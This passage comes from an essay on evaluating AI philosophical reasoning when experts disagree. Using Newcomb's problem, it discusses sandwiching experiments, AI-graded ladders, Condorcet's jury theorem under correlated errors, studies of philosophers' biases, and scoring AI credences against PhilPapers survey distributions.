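| What a theory implies | What does evidential decision theory recommend if the being is right exactly half the time? | Both boxes, because the expected winnings are $501,000 rather than $500,000 |
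| Misreading | Could the agent do better by tossing a coin? | No, because the being leaves Box 2 empty if it predicts a random choice |

The second question is a good test because superficial knowledge leads to the wrong answer. Novices who have learned that evidential decision theorists take one box will probably answer "one box", but the theory recommends taking both boxes at an accuracy of 50 percent, which is below the threshold of 50.05 percent.

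Experts can often rule out an answer even when they can't supply the correct one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgments to evaluate AI on hard tasks that span several specialties. For example, a question might have four options, one of them correct. If a specialist rules out one of the three wrong options at random, a wrong answer from the AI will be the ruled-out one a third of the time. So if specialists rule out 10 percent of an AI's answers, about 30 percent of all its answers are wrong.

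One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about the verdict on Newcomb's problem, but they can both rule out some steps in an essay about it. For example, both can reject the advice to toss a coin, even if they would replace it with different advice. This doesn't help with the verdict itself, because there are only two main options and ruling one out amounts to endorsing the other.

If novices pass this test, they can use an AI to catch mistakes that both camps recognize, which would be valuable because plenty of bad philosophy contains them. But an essay for one box and an essay for two boxes could both contain none. The selection rule removes the central question, which probability a rational agent should use, because experts disagree about it. Researchers would have to report how much of each essay they left out, since a perfect score would mean little if the remaining questions covered only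 the arithmetic and the summary of Nozick.

### Matching the experts' split

The second redesign still asks novices for a verdict but doesn't treat any verdict as the right answer. Researchers would ask a large group of novices about Newcomb's problem, let them discuss it with the AI, and ask again. They would then compare the novices' final answers with the reference distribution.

Novices probably start out divided differently from philosophers. Of the readers who wrote to Gardner and picked an answer, 71 percent took one box, compared with 44 percent of the philosophers who picked an answer. Gardner's correspondents were volunteers, so they are only a rough stand-in for novices. But if a group of students moved from 71 to 44 percent after talking to the AI, that would suggest that they had encountered the considerations that move philosophers and weighed them in roughly the same way. It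 would also show that the AI had not led everyone to the same answer.

Unfortunately, there are much easier ways to get to 44 percent. The AI could argue for one box to 44 percent of the students and for two boxes to the rest. Or the students could become so confused that they guessed. Guessing would produce about 50 percent, which is only six points from the philosophers' figure, and it takes roughly 300 students to shrink the margin of error to six points. Even if the totals matched perfectly, we wouldn't know whether any student had reasoned like a philosopher.

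Researchers could make the test harder by comparing the joint distribution of answers to several questions. For example, they could also ask about Nozick's case of the man who avoids an academic career because it would be evidence that he has a fatal gene. Students who took two boxes because they think only effects matter should find his reasoning absurd, while the answers of students who guessed would show no such pattern.

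The choice of which experts the students should match also matters. Decision theorists favor taking both boxes by a much wider margin than other philosophers do, so a group of students that matched the whole profession would fail to match the specialists. The experiment's design doesn't determine which result to prefer.

Failing the test is just as hard to interpret. The AI might find a decisive argument for one-boxing that no philosopher has thought of, and every student might understand it and be convinced. The students would then have the right answer, but their distribution would be as far from the experts' as possible. Scoring rules can measure that distance more precisely, but they can't measure how far the students are from the truth.

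### Grading as the experts grade

In the third redesign, participants grade essays instead of giving verdicts. Researchers collect essays of widely varying quality on both sides of Newcomb's problem, perhaps starting with rated arguments like those Cooper and colleagues collected. Philosophers grade the quality of each essay's reasoning without seeing one another's grades, and novices grade the same essays with the AI's help. Researchers then check whether the novices agree with the philosophers about as much as the philosophers agree with each other.

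Experts who disagree can still set a target for novices. Suppose two philosophers' grades correlate at 0.6 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement. We shouldn't expect a novice to predict a philosopher's grades much better than another philosopher can, so 0.6 is a sensible target. If unaided novices' grades correlate with philosophers' grades at 0.2, and assisted novices' at 0.5, the assistance has closed three quarters of the gap. This is the formula from the original design, with agreement in place of accuracy.

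But if the AI's own grades correlate with the philosophers' at 0.55, the novices have slightly reduced the agreement with the philosophers. Researchers should look especially at essays where the AI's grades were far from the philosophers'. Novices who grade those essays as the philosophers do, against the AI's advice, are showing some judgment of their own.

The philosophers' own positions could also bias their grades. If two-boxers give every one-boxing essay a low grade, they are grading the conclusion rather than the argument. Researchers can check for this by comparing how each camp grades essays that defend the other's view. They could then drop the essays on which the camps differ most, or average the grades so that both camps count equally. Dropping essays brings back the weakness of the first redesign, because the essays that divide the camps are probably the ones closest to the real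 dispute.

Passing this test would show that novices with an AI can stand in for philosophers as graders, at least for essays like the ones in the experiment. This would save money, since philosophers' time is scarce, and it would mean that people can learn to recognize expert standards without years of training. Passing would not show that the standards are good. If philosophers overrate technical sophistication, novices who have learned to grade like them will too, and this will count as a success in the experiment.

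### Repeating the procedure upward

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and philosophers may not stay better for long. Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" for that situation. Philosophers grade AIs' philosophical competence, and developers modify the AIs until they score well. If philosophers can recognize work better than their own, this should produce AIs somewhat better than most philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. At every step, graders reward good reasoning rather than agreement with their own views, though they would take a conclusion as bad as a flat Earth to be a sign of faulty reasoning.

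The plan depends on good philosophy being easier to recognize than to produce. Bentham's Bulldog points out that it is easier to see that the work of Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher, is excellent than to do philosophy at that level. But today's readers are helped by decades in which other philosophers have attacked, defended and built on Parfit's work. The graders on the ladder would have to recognize new work of that quality from the text alone.

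Readers of the piece at Forethought, the research organization that published it, also raised doubts. One asked why anyone should think that recognizing good philosophy is easier than producing it, and found this "not at all obvious". Programming, where answers can be checked, provides some evidence against the assumption. Sinha and colleagues (2025), cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that language models often fail to refute subtly wrong solutions to programming problems, even when they can write correct solutions themselves.

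Researchers could use the third redesign to test the lower rungs, for example by having undergraduates grade essays by doctoral students and professors, then comparing their grades with those of a philosophy faculty. If undergraduates can't tell a good professor from a merely fluent one, the ladder has a problem at its lower rungs. If they can, that is encouraging, but no one has the expertise to run the same check on the top rungs. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ability to recognize better work might run out at some point, but would be a bit surprised if it stopped abruptly.

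Small failures also add up. Suppose the graders at each step have a 95 percent chance of picking AIs that are better at philosophy, rather than AIs that only seem better to them. Over ten steps, the chance that they never go wrong is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Later graders might correct an earlier mistake, which would improve the odds, but they might also have inherited the taste that caused it.

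Bentham's Bulldog also objects that different ladders might lead to different views. The best possible Kantian, who bases ethics on duty and respect for persons, may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the best possible utilitarian. If so, graders could select perfectly for competence at every step and still end up with AIs that disagree about ethics as much as people do now.

The reply is an analogy with biology, where anyone who becomes competent enough can see that the theory of evolution is true. At some level of philosophical competence, the truth of certain moral theories may become just as clear. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people already seem to know philosophical truths that can be denied without contradiction, so competence must involve more than avoiding contradictions. This second point is stronger than the analogy, because biologists had fossils, breeding experiments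 and later DNA to bring them to agreement, and it is unclear what would do the same for Kantians and utilitarians.

Bentham's Bulldog therefore suggests building several ladders and trusting them where they converge. How much this would prove depends on why they converge. Models trained on the same human writing will pick up many of the same intuitions, as Bentham's Bulldog expects, and could agree for that reason alone.

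For a better test, developers could use Newcomb's problem, starting one ladder with one-boxers as the graders and another with two-boxers, and using models with different initial leanings on each. If both ladders arrived at the same answer, at least one would have ended with a view its initial graders rejected, and those graders' bias could not explain that. If each ladder ended with its initial graders' view, the graders would probably have been rewarding their own verdicts, despite instructions to grade only for competence.

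## How much a divided panel can tell us about the truth

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 418 philosophers favored two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 334 favored one. An evaluator who wants to use this vote as an answer key needs to know how strongly it supports two-boxing. Given the vote, the probability that two-boxing is correct could be anywhere from barely above 50% to nearly 100%, depending mostly on whether we assume that philosophers make their mistakes independently of one another.

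### A ceiling on how many experts are right

If the answers to a question exclude one another, at most one of them is correct. Everyone who is right must then have given the same answer, so the share of experts who are right can't exceed the share who gave the most popular answer:

share who are right ≤ max(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ)

In Newcomb's problem, 39.0 percent of respondents chose two boxes and 31.2 percent chose one box. If one of the two listed answers is correct, at most 39.0 percent of respondents are right.

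Some of the remaining respondents are undecided rather than mistaken. Among philosophers who picked exactly one of the two answers, at most 56 percent can be right. Such a limit holds only when the answers are incompatible, so it doesn't apply straightforwardly to the survey's question about ethical theories, where about 15 percent of respondents endorsed a combination.

Like Newcomb's problem, other survey questions have a low ceiling on the share of respondents who could be right. Across the questions about the external world, God, moral realism, free will, the mind, eating animals, teletransportation and Newcomb's problem, an average of only 56 percent of respondents would be right even if the most popular answer to each were correct.

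An evaluator who let one randomly chosen philosopher decide about Newcomb's problem would therefore get the correct answer at most 39 percent of the time. But this limit applies to individual philosophers, and a panel might do much better. Two-boxing could be both the correct answer and the panel's most popular one, even though most of the panel didn't choose it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority in 1785. As Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, set it out, a group votes between two alternatives, exactly one of which is correct. Condorcet made two assumptions about the voters:

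- Each voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half.
- Whether one voter is right is independent of whether any other voter is.

Given these assumptions, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 1,000 will be right about 99.9 percent of the time.

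That is the probability before anyone counts the votes. Jaksland (2022), in *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, distinguishes it from the probability that the majority is right given a particular result, which is what an evaluator with a completed survey needs. Suppose the 1,000 voters split 550 to 450. If the majority is right, 550 people got the question right and 450 got it wrong, and the probability of those votes is 0.55⁵⁵⁰ × 0.45⁴⁵⁰. If the minority is right, the exponents trade places. Dividing the first by the second gives

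(0.55 / 0.45)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 500 million

An evaluator who initially thought the two answers equally likely should now favor the majority's answer by about 500 million to one. The exponent is the majority's lead in votes, so the odds depend on that lead rather than on the majority's share of the vote. Jaksland cites a smaller example from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, in which 50 people who are each right 60 percent of the time split 30 to 20. The majority then has a 98 percent chance of being right.

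By the same formula, the two-boxers' lead of 84 votes gives odds of about 21 million to one in favor of two-boxing. If those odds were correct, Newcomb's problem would be all but settled, yet decision theorists still disagree about it.

One reason to doubt this result is that it assumes philosophers are right more often than not. If each were right only 45 percent of the time, the same votes would favor one-boxing by 21 million to one. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention an argument that people can't stay worse than chance for long, because anyone who discovers that they are usually wrong can reverse their judgments. But philosophers get no feedback that would let them discover this.

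Having more than two options is less of a problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem to any number of options. In this version, each voter must be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one, but can be less than 50% likely to pick it.

### When experts make the same mistakes

Independence is the more serious problem. Let ρ be the average correlation between two experts' errors. It is 0 if learning that one expert is wrong tells us nothing about whether the other is, and 1 if they are always wrong together. Score each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If σ² is the variance of one expert's score, the variance of the average score of n experts is

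σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent experts it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts, meaning the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as the panel:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 1,000 experts have an average error correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1), or about 10, independent experts. A 55 to 45 percent split among ten people is a lead of one vote, so the odds that the majority is right are about 1.2 to one instead of 500 million to one. Asking a single philosopher who is right 55 percent of the time would give the same odds.

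Much weaker correlations also do a lot of damage. This table gives the results for 1,000 experts who are each right 55 percent of the time and split 550 to 450:

| Average error correlation | Effective number of experts | Odds that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 million to 1 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 23,000 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 6 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 to 1 |

Putting the effective number into Condorcet's formula is a shortcut, but it gives nearly the same odds as a fuller model in which a shared cause raises or lowers everyone's accuracy together.

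Recruiting more philosophers doesn't help much either, because the effective number approaches 1/ρ as n grows. A panel with an average correlation of 0.1 can never be worth more than ten independent experts. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a large group can still converge on the correct answer under a suitable voting rule if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. An evaluator should therefore look for philosophers who are unlikely to share one another's mistakes. Twenty philosophers with an average correlation of 0.02 are worth about 14 independent ones, which is more than the 1,000 philosophers in the example are worth.

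Nobody knows how correlated philosophers' errors are, because measuring that would require knowing which of their answers are wrong. The 0.1 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to think the true figure isn't close to zero.

Shared training is one reason philosophers' votes may not be independent. Of the 1,245 survey respondents who said where they earned their doctorate, 835 (67 percent) named the United States. Jaksland cites Brandon Carey and Jonathan Matheson, who point out that philosophers who attended the same school, took the same classes or had the same advisor will tend to vote alike, so their combined opinions should count for less.

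Philosophers also read the same texts. Nearly everyone who works on Newcomb's problem starts from Nozick's presentation and knows the same two arguments. Jaksland uses a model by Franz Dietrich and Christian List in which voters see only a shared body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, an ideal interpreter, who draws the best possible conclusion from it, will be wrong, and so will most competent voters. If an ideal interpreter would be right 70 percent of the time, no panel of any size can be expected to do better.

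Jaksland argues that this ceiling must usually be fairly high. The argument is aimed at sceptics who say that philosophers should give up their beliefs when they discover that others disagree. Their view presupposes that the evidence was good enough to justify those beliefs beforehand. That is a fair reply to them, but an evaluator who wants to know whether to trust philosophers at all has no reason to accept the presupposition.

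A third source of correlation is self-selection, which may account for part of the theist majority among philosophers of religion. People who find the usual style of argument unconvincing may also leave philosophy early, so surveys of professionals would miss them.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that holding these shared causes fixed can make people's errors independent, but that we then can't assume each person is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer in a security video. Given that evidence, the jurors' remaining errors might be independent, since they depend on things like attention and hunger. But most jurors will convict, so they are no longer right more often than not. Similarly, if Nozick's description of the boxes makes the dominance argument look better than it is, philosophers who read it independently will still mostly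 reach the wrong answer. Condorcet's assumptions of independence and competence are each plausible under some definition of the probabilities, but not under the same one.

Dietrich and Spiekermann still assume that voters' judgments are independent once the causes they share are held fixed, but they weaken the assumption that each voter is right more often than not. They require only that voters face problems they tend to get right more often than problems they tend to get wrong to the same degree. Under these assumptions, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below certainty.

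Jaksland, who is more optimistic, calculates the lowest accuracy a majority could have, given the voters' average accuracy and correlation. With an average accuracy of 75 percent and a correlation of 0.1, a majority of 1,000 voters is right at least 77 percent of the time, more often than its average member. At an average accuracy of 55 percent, however, the minimum is only 9 percent. The guarantee is useful if philosophers are individually quite reliable, which is hard to believe about a question on which at most 56 percent of those who take a side are right.

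Correlation also affects how much weight to give specialists. Decision theorists in the survey favored two boxes by about 35 to 10. With the same accuracy of 55 percent and correlation of 0.1, this vote gives odds of about 2.5 to one, compared with 1.25 to one from the whole profession. But decision theorists learn from one another, so their errors may be more correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the odds fall to 1.24 to one, about the same as the odds from the profession's much smaller majority. Votes by AI judges need the same adjustment, since their errors may be correlated too.

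### Experiments on philosophers' judgment

Training might make philosophers so reliable that a few shared mistakes hardly matter. Some philosophers claim this about judgments of hypothetical cases. Psychologists had found that irrelevant details affect what ordinary people say about such cases, and the "expertise defense" holds that professional philosophers are less susceptible. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, points out that researchers can easily test this by running the same experiments on philosophers.

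Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people saw moral scenarios affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. The order even affected which general principles philosophers endorsed. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds, roughly, that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. The share of philosophers who endorsed it was 62 or 46 percent, depending on which cases they had seen first.

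The follow-up, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), tested philosophers under conditions meant to help them do better. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Each rated two trolley cases on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. In one case, the agent always diverted the vehicle onto a single person. In the other, the agent either pushed someone into its path or dropped someone there by opening a trapdoor with a lever.

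Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. During the delay, they were asked to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case. A philosopher who knows the trolley literature could easily have guessed which case was coming next.

Twenty-four percent of participants rated diverting and pushing as morally equivalent when diverting came first, compared with 45 percent when it came second. Philosophers showed about the same effect as everyone else, and it was not reduced by enforced reflection, familiarity with the problem, self-reported expertise or having held a stable opinion beforehand. The share who rated their two cases as equivalent rose from 26 to 56 percent among philosophy professors who specialize in ethics and from 42 to 52 percent among other philosophers, although the difference between the groups could be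 due to chance.

The second part of the experiment tested whether wording affected participants' choices. In one scenario, an unusual disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One program saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants instead read how many people would die under each program. In the first such scenario they saw, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32 percent did when they were described as lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83 and 43 percent.

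So a panel of philosophers would have returned a large majority for or against the gamble, depending on the wording. Under Condorcet's formula, which assumes that voters are independent, each majority would be overwhelming evidence for its answer, even though the two answers are opposite. An evaluator who sends every panelist the same text risks giving them all the same bias. Randomly varying the wording and order would expose a majority that depends on the presentation, though it wouldn't show which answer is right.

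*Moral intuitions* (Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, 2013) found that philosophers, like other people, judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves than when they imagine someone else doing it. The bias was about as large in philosophers but ran in the opposite direction. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) found that judgments about free will varied with personality even among experts.

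One reply from defenders of philosophical expertise is that some of these "biases" might be rational. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the safe program really is better under the first description and worse under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second scenario participants saw, but its effect there was smaller. They would also expect experts, who know the numbers are meant to be exact, to show a smaller effect than other people.

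Another reply is that these effects may be confined to a few famous cases. The PhilPapers survey found a similar order effect for the trolley cases but almost none among thousands of other pairs of questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's evidence about principles is also mixed. In 2015 they failed to replicate the order effect on philosophers' endorsement of double effect, with 59 percent endorsing it in one order and 62 percent in the other. They still suspect that people with enough expertise would resist order and framing effects, but say they have not found any such people.

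For evaluating AI, the most important reply is that philosophers are experts at assessing arguments rather than at knowing which position is correct. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier findings that philosophers do unusually well on a test of math problems with tempting wrong answers, and that philosophy graduate students evaluate arguments and evidence better than several comparison groups. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo 2025) distinguishes strong moral experts, who know which moral position is correct, from weak moral experts, who know which positions deserve serious consideration and can work out what follows from each. Mintz-Woo credits moral philosophers with only weak expertise, partly because nobody can reliably tell which group has the right moral beliefs. If philosophers have only weak expertise, an evaluator can trust a panel's judgment that an argument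 for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is valid without trusting its vote that two-boxing is correct.

### What to do with a split vote

Philosophers debate how people should respond to disagreement. The debate is mostly about people who already hold a view and learn that others reject it, whereas an evaluator may have no view at all. But each position in the debate has implications for how an evaluator should treat a vote like the one on Newcomb's problem.

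Conciliationists hold that learning of a disagreement should make people less confident. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Each should now be much less sure of their answer. The same goes for philosophers who are "epistemic peers", who know the same evidence and arguments and are equally able to judge them. Christensen expects that this view would often require philosophers to withhold belief. Critics reply that conciliationism is itself controversial, so conciliationists should apparently lose confidence in it too.

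A conciliationist evaluator would stay close to 50–50 on Newcomb's problem and expect an AI to do the same. The evaluator would mark an essay down as overconfident for calling either one-boxing or two-boxing obviously correct.

On steadfast views, a person who has judged the arguments correctly can keep a belief that equally capable people reject, because their disagreement doesn't make the arguments any worse. An evaluator who has studied Newcomb's problem and reached a conclusion could therefore grade the AI by that conclusion, whatever the panel thinks. But mistaken evaluators will also believe they have judged the arguments correctly. And steadfast views don't help evaluators who turned to a panel because they had no view of their own.

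Kelly and Thomas Grundmann defend a compromise that gives weight to how many philosophers hold each view. Grundmann imagines 100 equally capable philosophers, 99 of whom agree, and finds it absurd that the 99 should suspend judgment because one disagrees. By this standard, an evaluator may grade answers against a lopsided vote, after discounting it for correlated errors. The 80 percent majority who think we can know the external world might qualify, but the vote on Newcomb's problem would not.

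Jason Brennan argues that an outsider who has no philosophical views, and who wants true ones and wants to avoid false ones, has no good reason to take up philosophy, because philosophers disagree so much that studying it is more likely to lead to false beliefs than true ones. Bryan Frances argues that when philosophers know that many of their intellectual superiors reject something they believe, that belief is often in poor epistemic standing.

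An evaluator with no view of Newcomb's problem is in much the same position as Brennan's outsider, since at most 39 percent of the philosophers who have considered the problem have reached the correct answer, whichever of the two it is. A sceptical evaluator would refuse to grade verdicts on such questions and would use philosophers only to check for errors that both sides recognize.

Permissivists hold that two people who share all their evidence can disagree and both be rational. In the 2020 survey, 70.2 percent of those who answered accepted or leaned toward this position, and 19.4 percent opposed it. One argument for it is that people can reasonably give different weight to considerations such as simplicity and fit with common sense. Critics object that someone who thinks the evidence permits either answer might as well choose by tossing a coin.

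If permissivism is true, a panel can split without anyone having reasoned badly. The ceiling still applies, because two reasonable answers can't both be correct if they exclude each other. But a permissivist evaluator could give full marks to an essay defending either choice in Newcomb's problem, provided it reasons well from a defensible starting point. The panel would then have to decide which starting points are defensible, and one-boxers and two-boxers may agree on that more easily than on the choice itself.

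## Scoring an AI against the distribution of expert opinion

The vote on Newcomb's problem measures how philosophers divide between taking one box and taking two, though it doesn't establish which choice is right. An evaluator can therefore score an AI on whether its answers reflect that division, the reference distribution, instead of scoring it against one correct answer. This method, called the distribution target, suits questions that split experts because it requires neither a majority nor a decision about who is right.

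### Reporting, sampling and credence

An AI can match the distribution of expert opinion by reporting it. If asked what philosophers think about Newcomb's problem, for example, it would reply that 39 percent favor taking two boxes, 31 percent favor taking one, and 30 percent give some other answer.

It can also mean sampling from the distribution. If a thousand users ask what to do, the AI recommends taking both boxes to about 390 of them, one box to about 310 and something else to the rest.

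Finally, it can mean adopting the shares as credences, or degrees of confidence. The AI is then 39 percent confident that taking both boxes is right, and every essay it writes shows that level of confidence.

An AI only needs to remember the survey results to report them. It can do so and still argue for taking one box in Newcomb's problem in every conversation, just as a historian of religion can state how many people believe in reincarnation without believing in it.

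Sampling is harder because each conversation usually starts afresh, so the AI can't count how often it has already given each answer. It has to choose at random with the right probabilities each time, and language models do this badly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested ten prompting methods on five target distributions. When the model had to give one sample at a time, between 43 and 52 percent of the probability fell on the wrong answers, and neither examples nor step-by-step reasoning fixed this. When the model had to describe the same distributions, the figure was 3 percent.

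*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found such a gap for human opinions, and *BehaviorBench* (2026) still finds it in most general-purpose models. Developers may be able to close it by training models to sample from the distributions they state, as *Sample What You Say* (2026) does.

An AI's answers across many conversations could match the distribution of expert opinion perfectly without the AI having the right credences. It could be certain that two-boxing is right in one conversation and that one-boxing is right in the next. Its next-word probabilities don't directly reveal its confidence either. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that they are usually much more concentrated than human opinion. To assess credences, an evaluator has to ask the AI for its odds and then check whether its essays and advice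 fit them.

### The mathematics of the score

Suppose the AI states a probability q for each possible answer. The evaluator picks a philosopher at random and looks up that philosopher's answer. The logarithmic score is then

−log₂ q(answer)

in bits, and lower is better. An AI that gave the philosopher's answer a probability of one half scores 1 bit. A probability of one eighth costs 3 bits, and a probability of zero costs infinitely many.

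The Brier score is gentler. It is

Σ (qᵢ − oᵢ)²

where oᵢ is 1 for the answer the philosopher gave and 0 for every other answer. Its worst possible value is 2.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that stating one's true probabilities gives the best expected score. Some natural-looking rules lack this property, such as one that awards points equal to the probability the AI gave to the philosopher's answer. Under that rule, stating the exact share of philosophers who hold each view on Newcomb's problem would earn 0.34 points on average, while putting all the probability on two boxes would earn 0.39. An AI trained with this rule would learn to express certainty it lacks in the most popular view.

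Averaged over all the philosophers, the logarithmic score is the cross-entropy between their distribution p and the AI's distribution q:

H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of expert opinion, which depends only on the philosophers. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ), which measures how much the AI's errors in predicting the shares add to its score. Because ln x is never greater than x − 1, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p. So the lowest score an AI can get is the entropy, and it gets that score only if its shares match the philosophers' exactly.

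The survey's headline shares for Newcomb's problem add up to 100.4 percent because a few people endorsed both answers. Dividing by the total gives 31.1 percent for one box, 38.8 percent for two boxes and 30.1 percent for other. An AI that states these shares scores about 1.58 bits, the entropy of the split.

Now take an AI that puts 90 percent on two boxes and 5 percent on each alternative. It loses only 0.152 bits when the philosopher is a two-boxer, but 4.322 bits otherwise:

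0.388 × 0.152 + 0.612 × 4.322 ≈ 2.70 bits

The AI's overconfidence therefore costs about 1.1 bits per philosopher. Under the Brier score, the matching AI averages 0.66 and the overconfident one 1.05.

But an AI that knows nothing about the survey and gives each answer a probability of one third scores 1.585 bits, only 0.01 bits worse than an AI that knows the exact distribution. When opinion is this evenly divided, the score penalizes overconfidence but barely separates an AI that knows the distribution from one that doesn't.

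### Where the method comes from

Machine-learning researchers have dealt with disagreement among human judges for decades. To teach a program to detect sarcasm, for example, they have several people, known as annotators, label each text. Traditionally, they kept the majority label and treated dissent as noise. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) describes how this changed. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed in 2019 that annotators often disagree because a text is ambiguous, and in 2022 Plank argued that "human label variation" reflects differences of interpretation rather than error.

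The Learning With Disagreements competitions turned this idea into a test. The first, in 2021, combined six existing datasets. The second, in 2023, focused on subjective judgments such as what counts as hate speech, and *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) left open how best to evaluate the entries. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third. In one of that competition's items, four annotators judged whether "have you seen an alien craft" and "have you ever seen an alien" are the same question. On a scale from −5 to 5, they answered −1, −3, 5 and 4, so the average of 1.25 represents none of their views.

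Teams in 2025 could predict either the share of annotators who chose each label or what each annotator would choose. The three best teams predicted each annotator's choice and derived the shares from those predictions. The winning team gained most from showing a language model each annotator's earlier labels, while demographic information added almost nothing.

However, it only modestly outperformed a baseline that predicted the same shares for every text. On irony, its predicted shares differed from the real ones by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.52 for the baseline. Part of the remaining error is probably noise, since a typical text had only about five annotators. The test also included only annotators whose earlier labels the teams had seen, so it doesn't show how well the systems would predict a new annotator's labels.

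The organizers replaced cross-entropy with other measures, citing research that found cross-entropy can behave counterintuitively. One replacement, the Manhattan distance, is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. Another, the Wasserstein distance, also depends on how far apart the answers are. This would suit PhilPapers' scale from rejecting a view to accepting it, because predicting that someone accepts two-boxing when they only lean toward it is a smaller error than predicting that they favor one-boxing.

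The Manhattan distance works if the evaluator compares the AI with the whole table of shares. If the evaluator instead compares it with one philosopher at a time, the AI again scores best by putting all its weight on the most popular answer.

One dataset in the 2025 competition came from a project that tried to separate disagreement from error. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. They then judged whether each explanation was valid, including their own. Philosophers could do the same with Newcomb's problem. The reference distribution would then count a two-boxer only if other philosophers, including one-boxers, judged the two-boxer's reasons valid.

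Once people started asking language models about politics and morality, researchers also made disagreement a goal for the models' behavior. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes three versions of this goal. A model with "Overton pluralism" presents all the reasonable views on a subject. A model with "steerable pluralism" takes up a particular perspective when the context calls for it. "Distributional pluralism" is the version that corresponds to the distribution target, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as

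P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

For a given question, the model should give each response about as often as people in a particular group do. This criterion is undefined until someone chooses the group. The group's response frequencies are also estimates, since they come from a sample of people.

Developers can train a model directly to match a distribution of opinion. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model on American opinion surveys with a cross-entropy loss. On questions the model had not seen, its average Wasserstein distance from the public's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. But a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

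Other kinds of training may have the opposite effect. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers became worse at predicting how annotators disagree. This is a concern for philosophy if AIs learn to reason mostly from mathematics and code. As of November 2026, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), researchers have found only a partial match between models' output distributions and human disagreement.

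### Whose opinions, and which answers

An evaluator using the distribution target for Newcomb's problem must first choose between the whole profession and the decision theorists. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 21 percent of decision theorists favor one box and 73 percent favor two, which leaves about 6 percent for other answers. The table shows the divergence, in bits, for four AIs. In the middle column, the probabilities for one box and two boxes are rescaled to add up to 1.

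| AI's probabilities (one box / two boxes / other) | All philosophers | All philosophers, without "other" | Decision theorists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 / 39 / 30, matching all philosophers | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| One third each | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 21 / 73 / 6, matching decision theorists | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 5 / 90 / 5 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.23 |

The AI that puts 90 percent on taking two boxes scores worst by a wide margin against the whole profession, but against the decision theorists it scores better than the AI that matches the profession perfectly. So its answers look like partisanship or mild overconfidence, depending on the reference group.

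The sample included only 48 decision theorists, so the margin of error on the 73 percent is about 13 points, and the 6 percent for "other" represents about three people. Because the AI's score depends heavily on the comparison group, evaluators should choose the group before they see the AI's answers, or report the score against both groups.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to count "other" answers. Excluding them cuts the penalty for an AI that agrees with the decision theorists from 0.52 bits to 0.17, so most of that AI's apparent error came from mispredicting how many philosophers would decline to choose a side.

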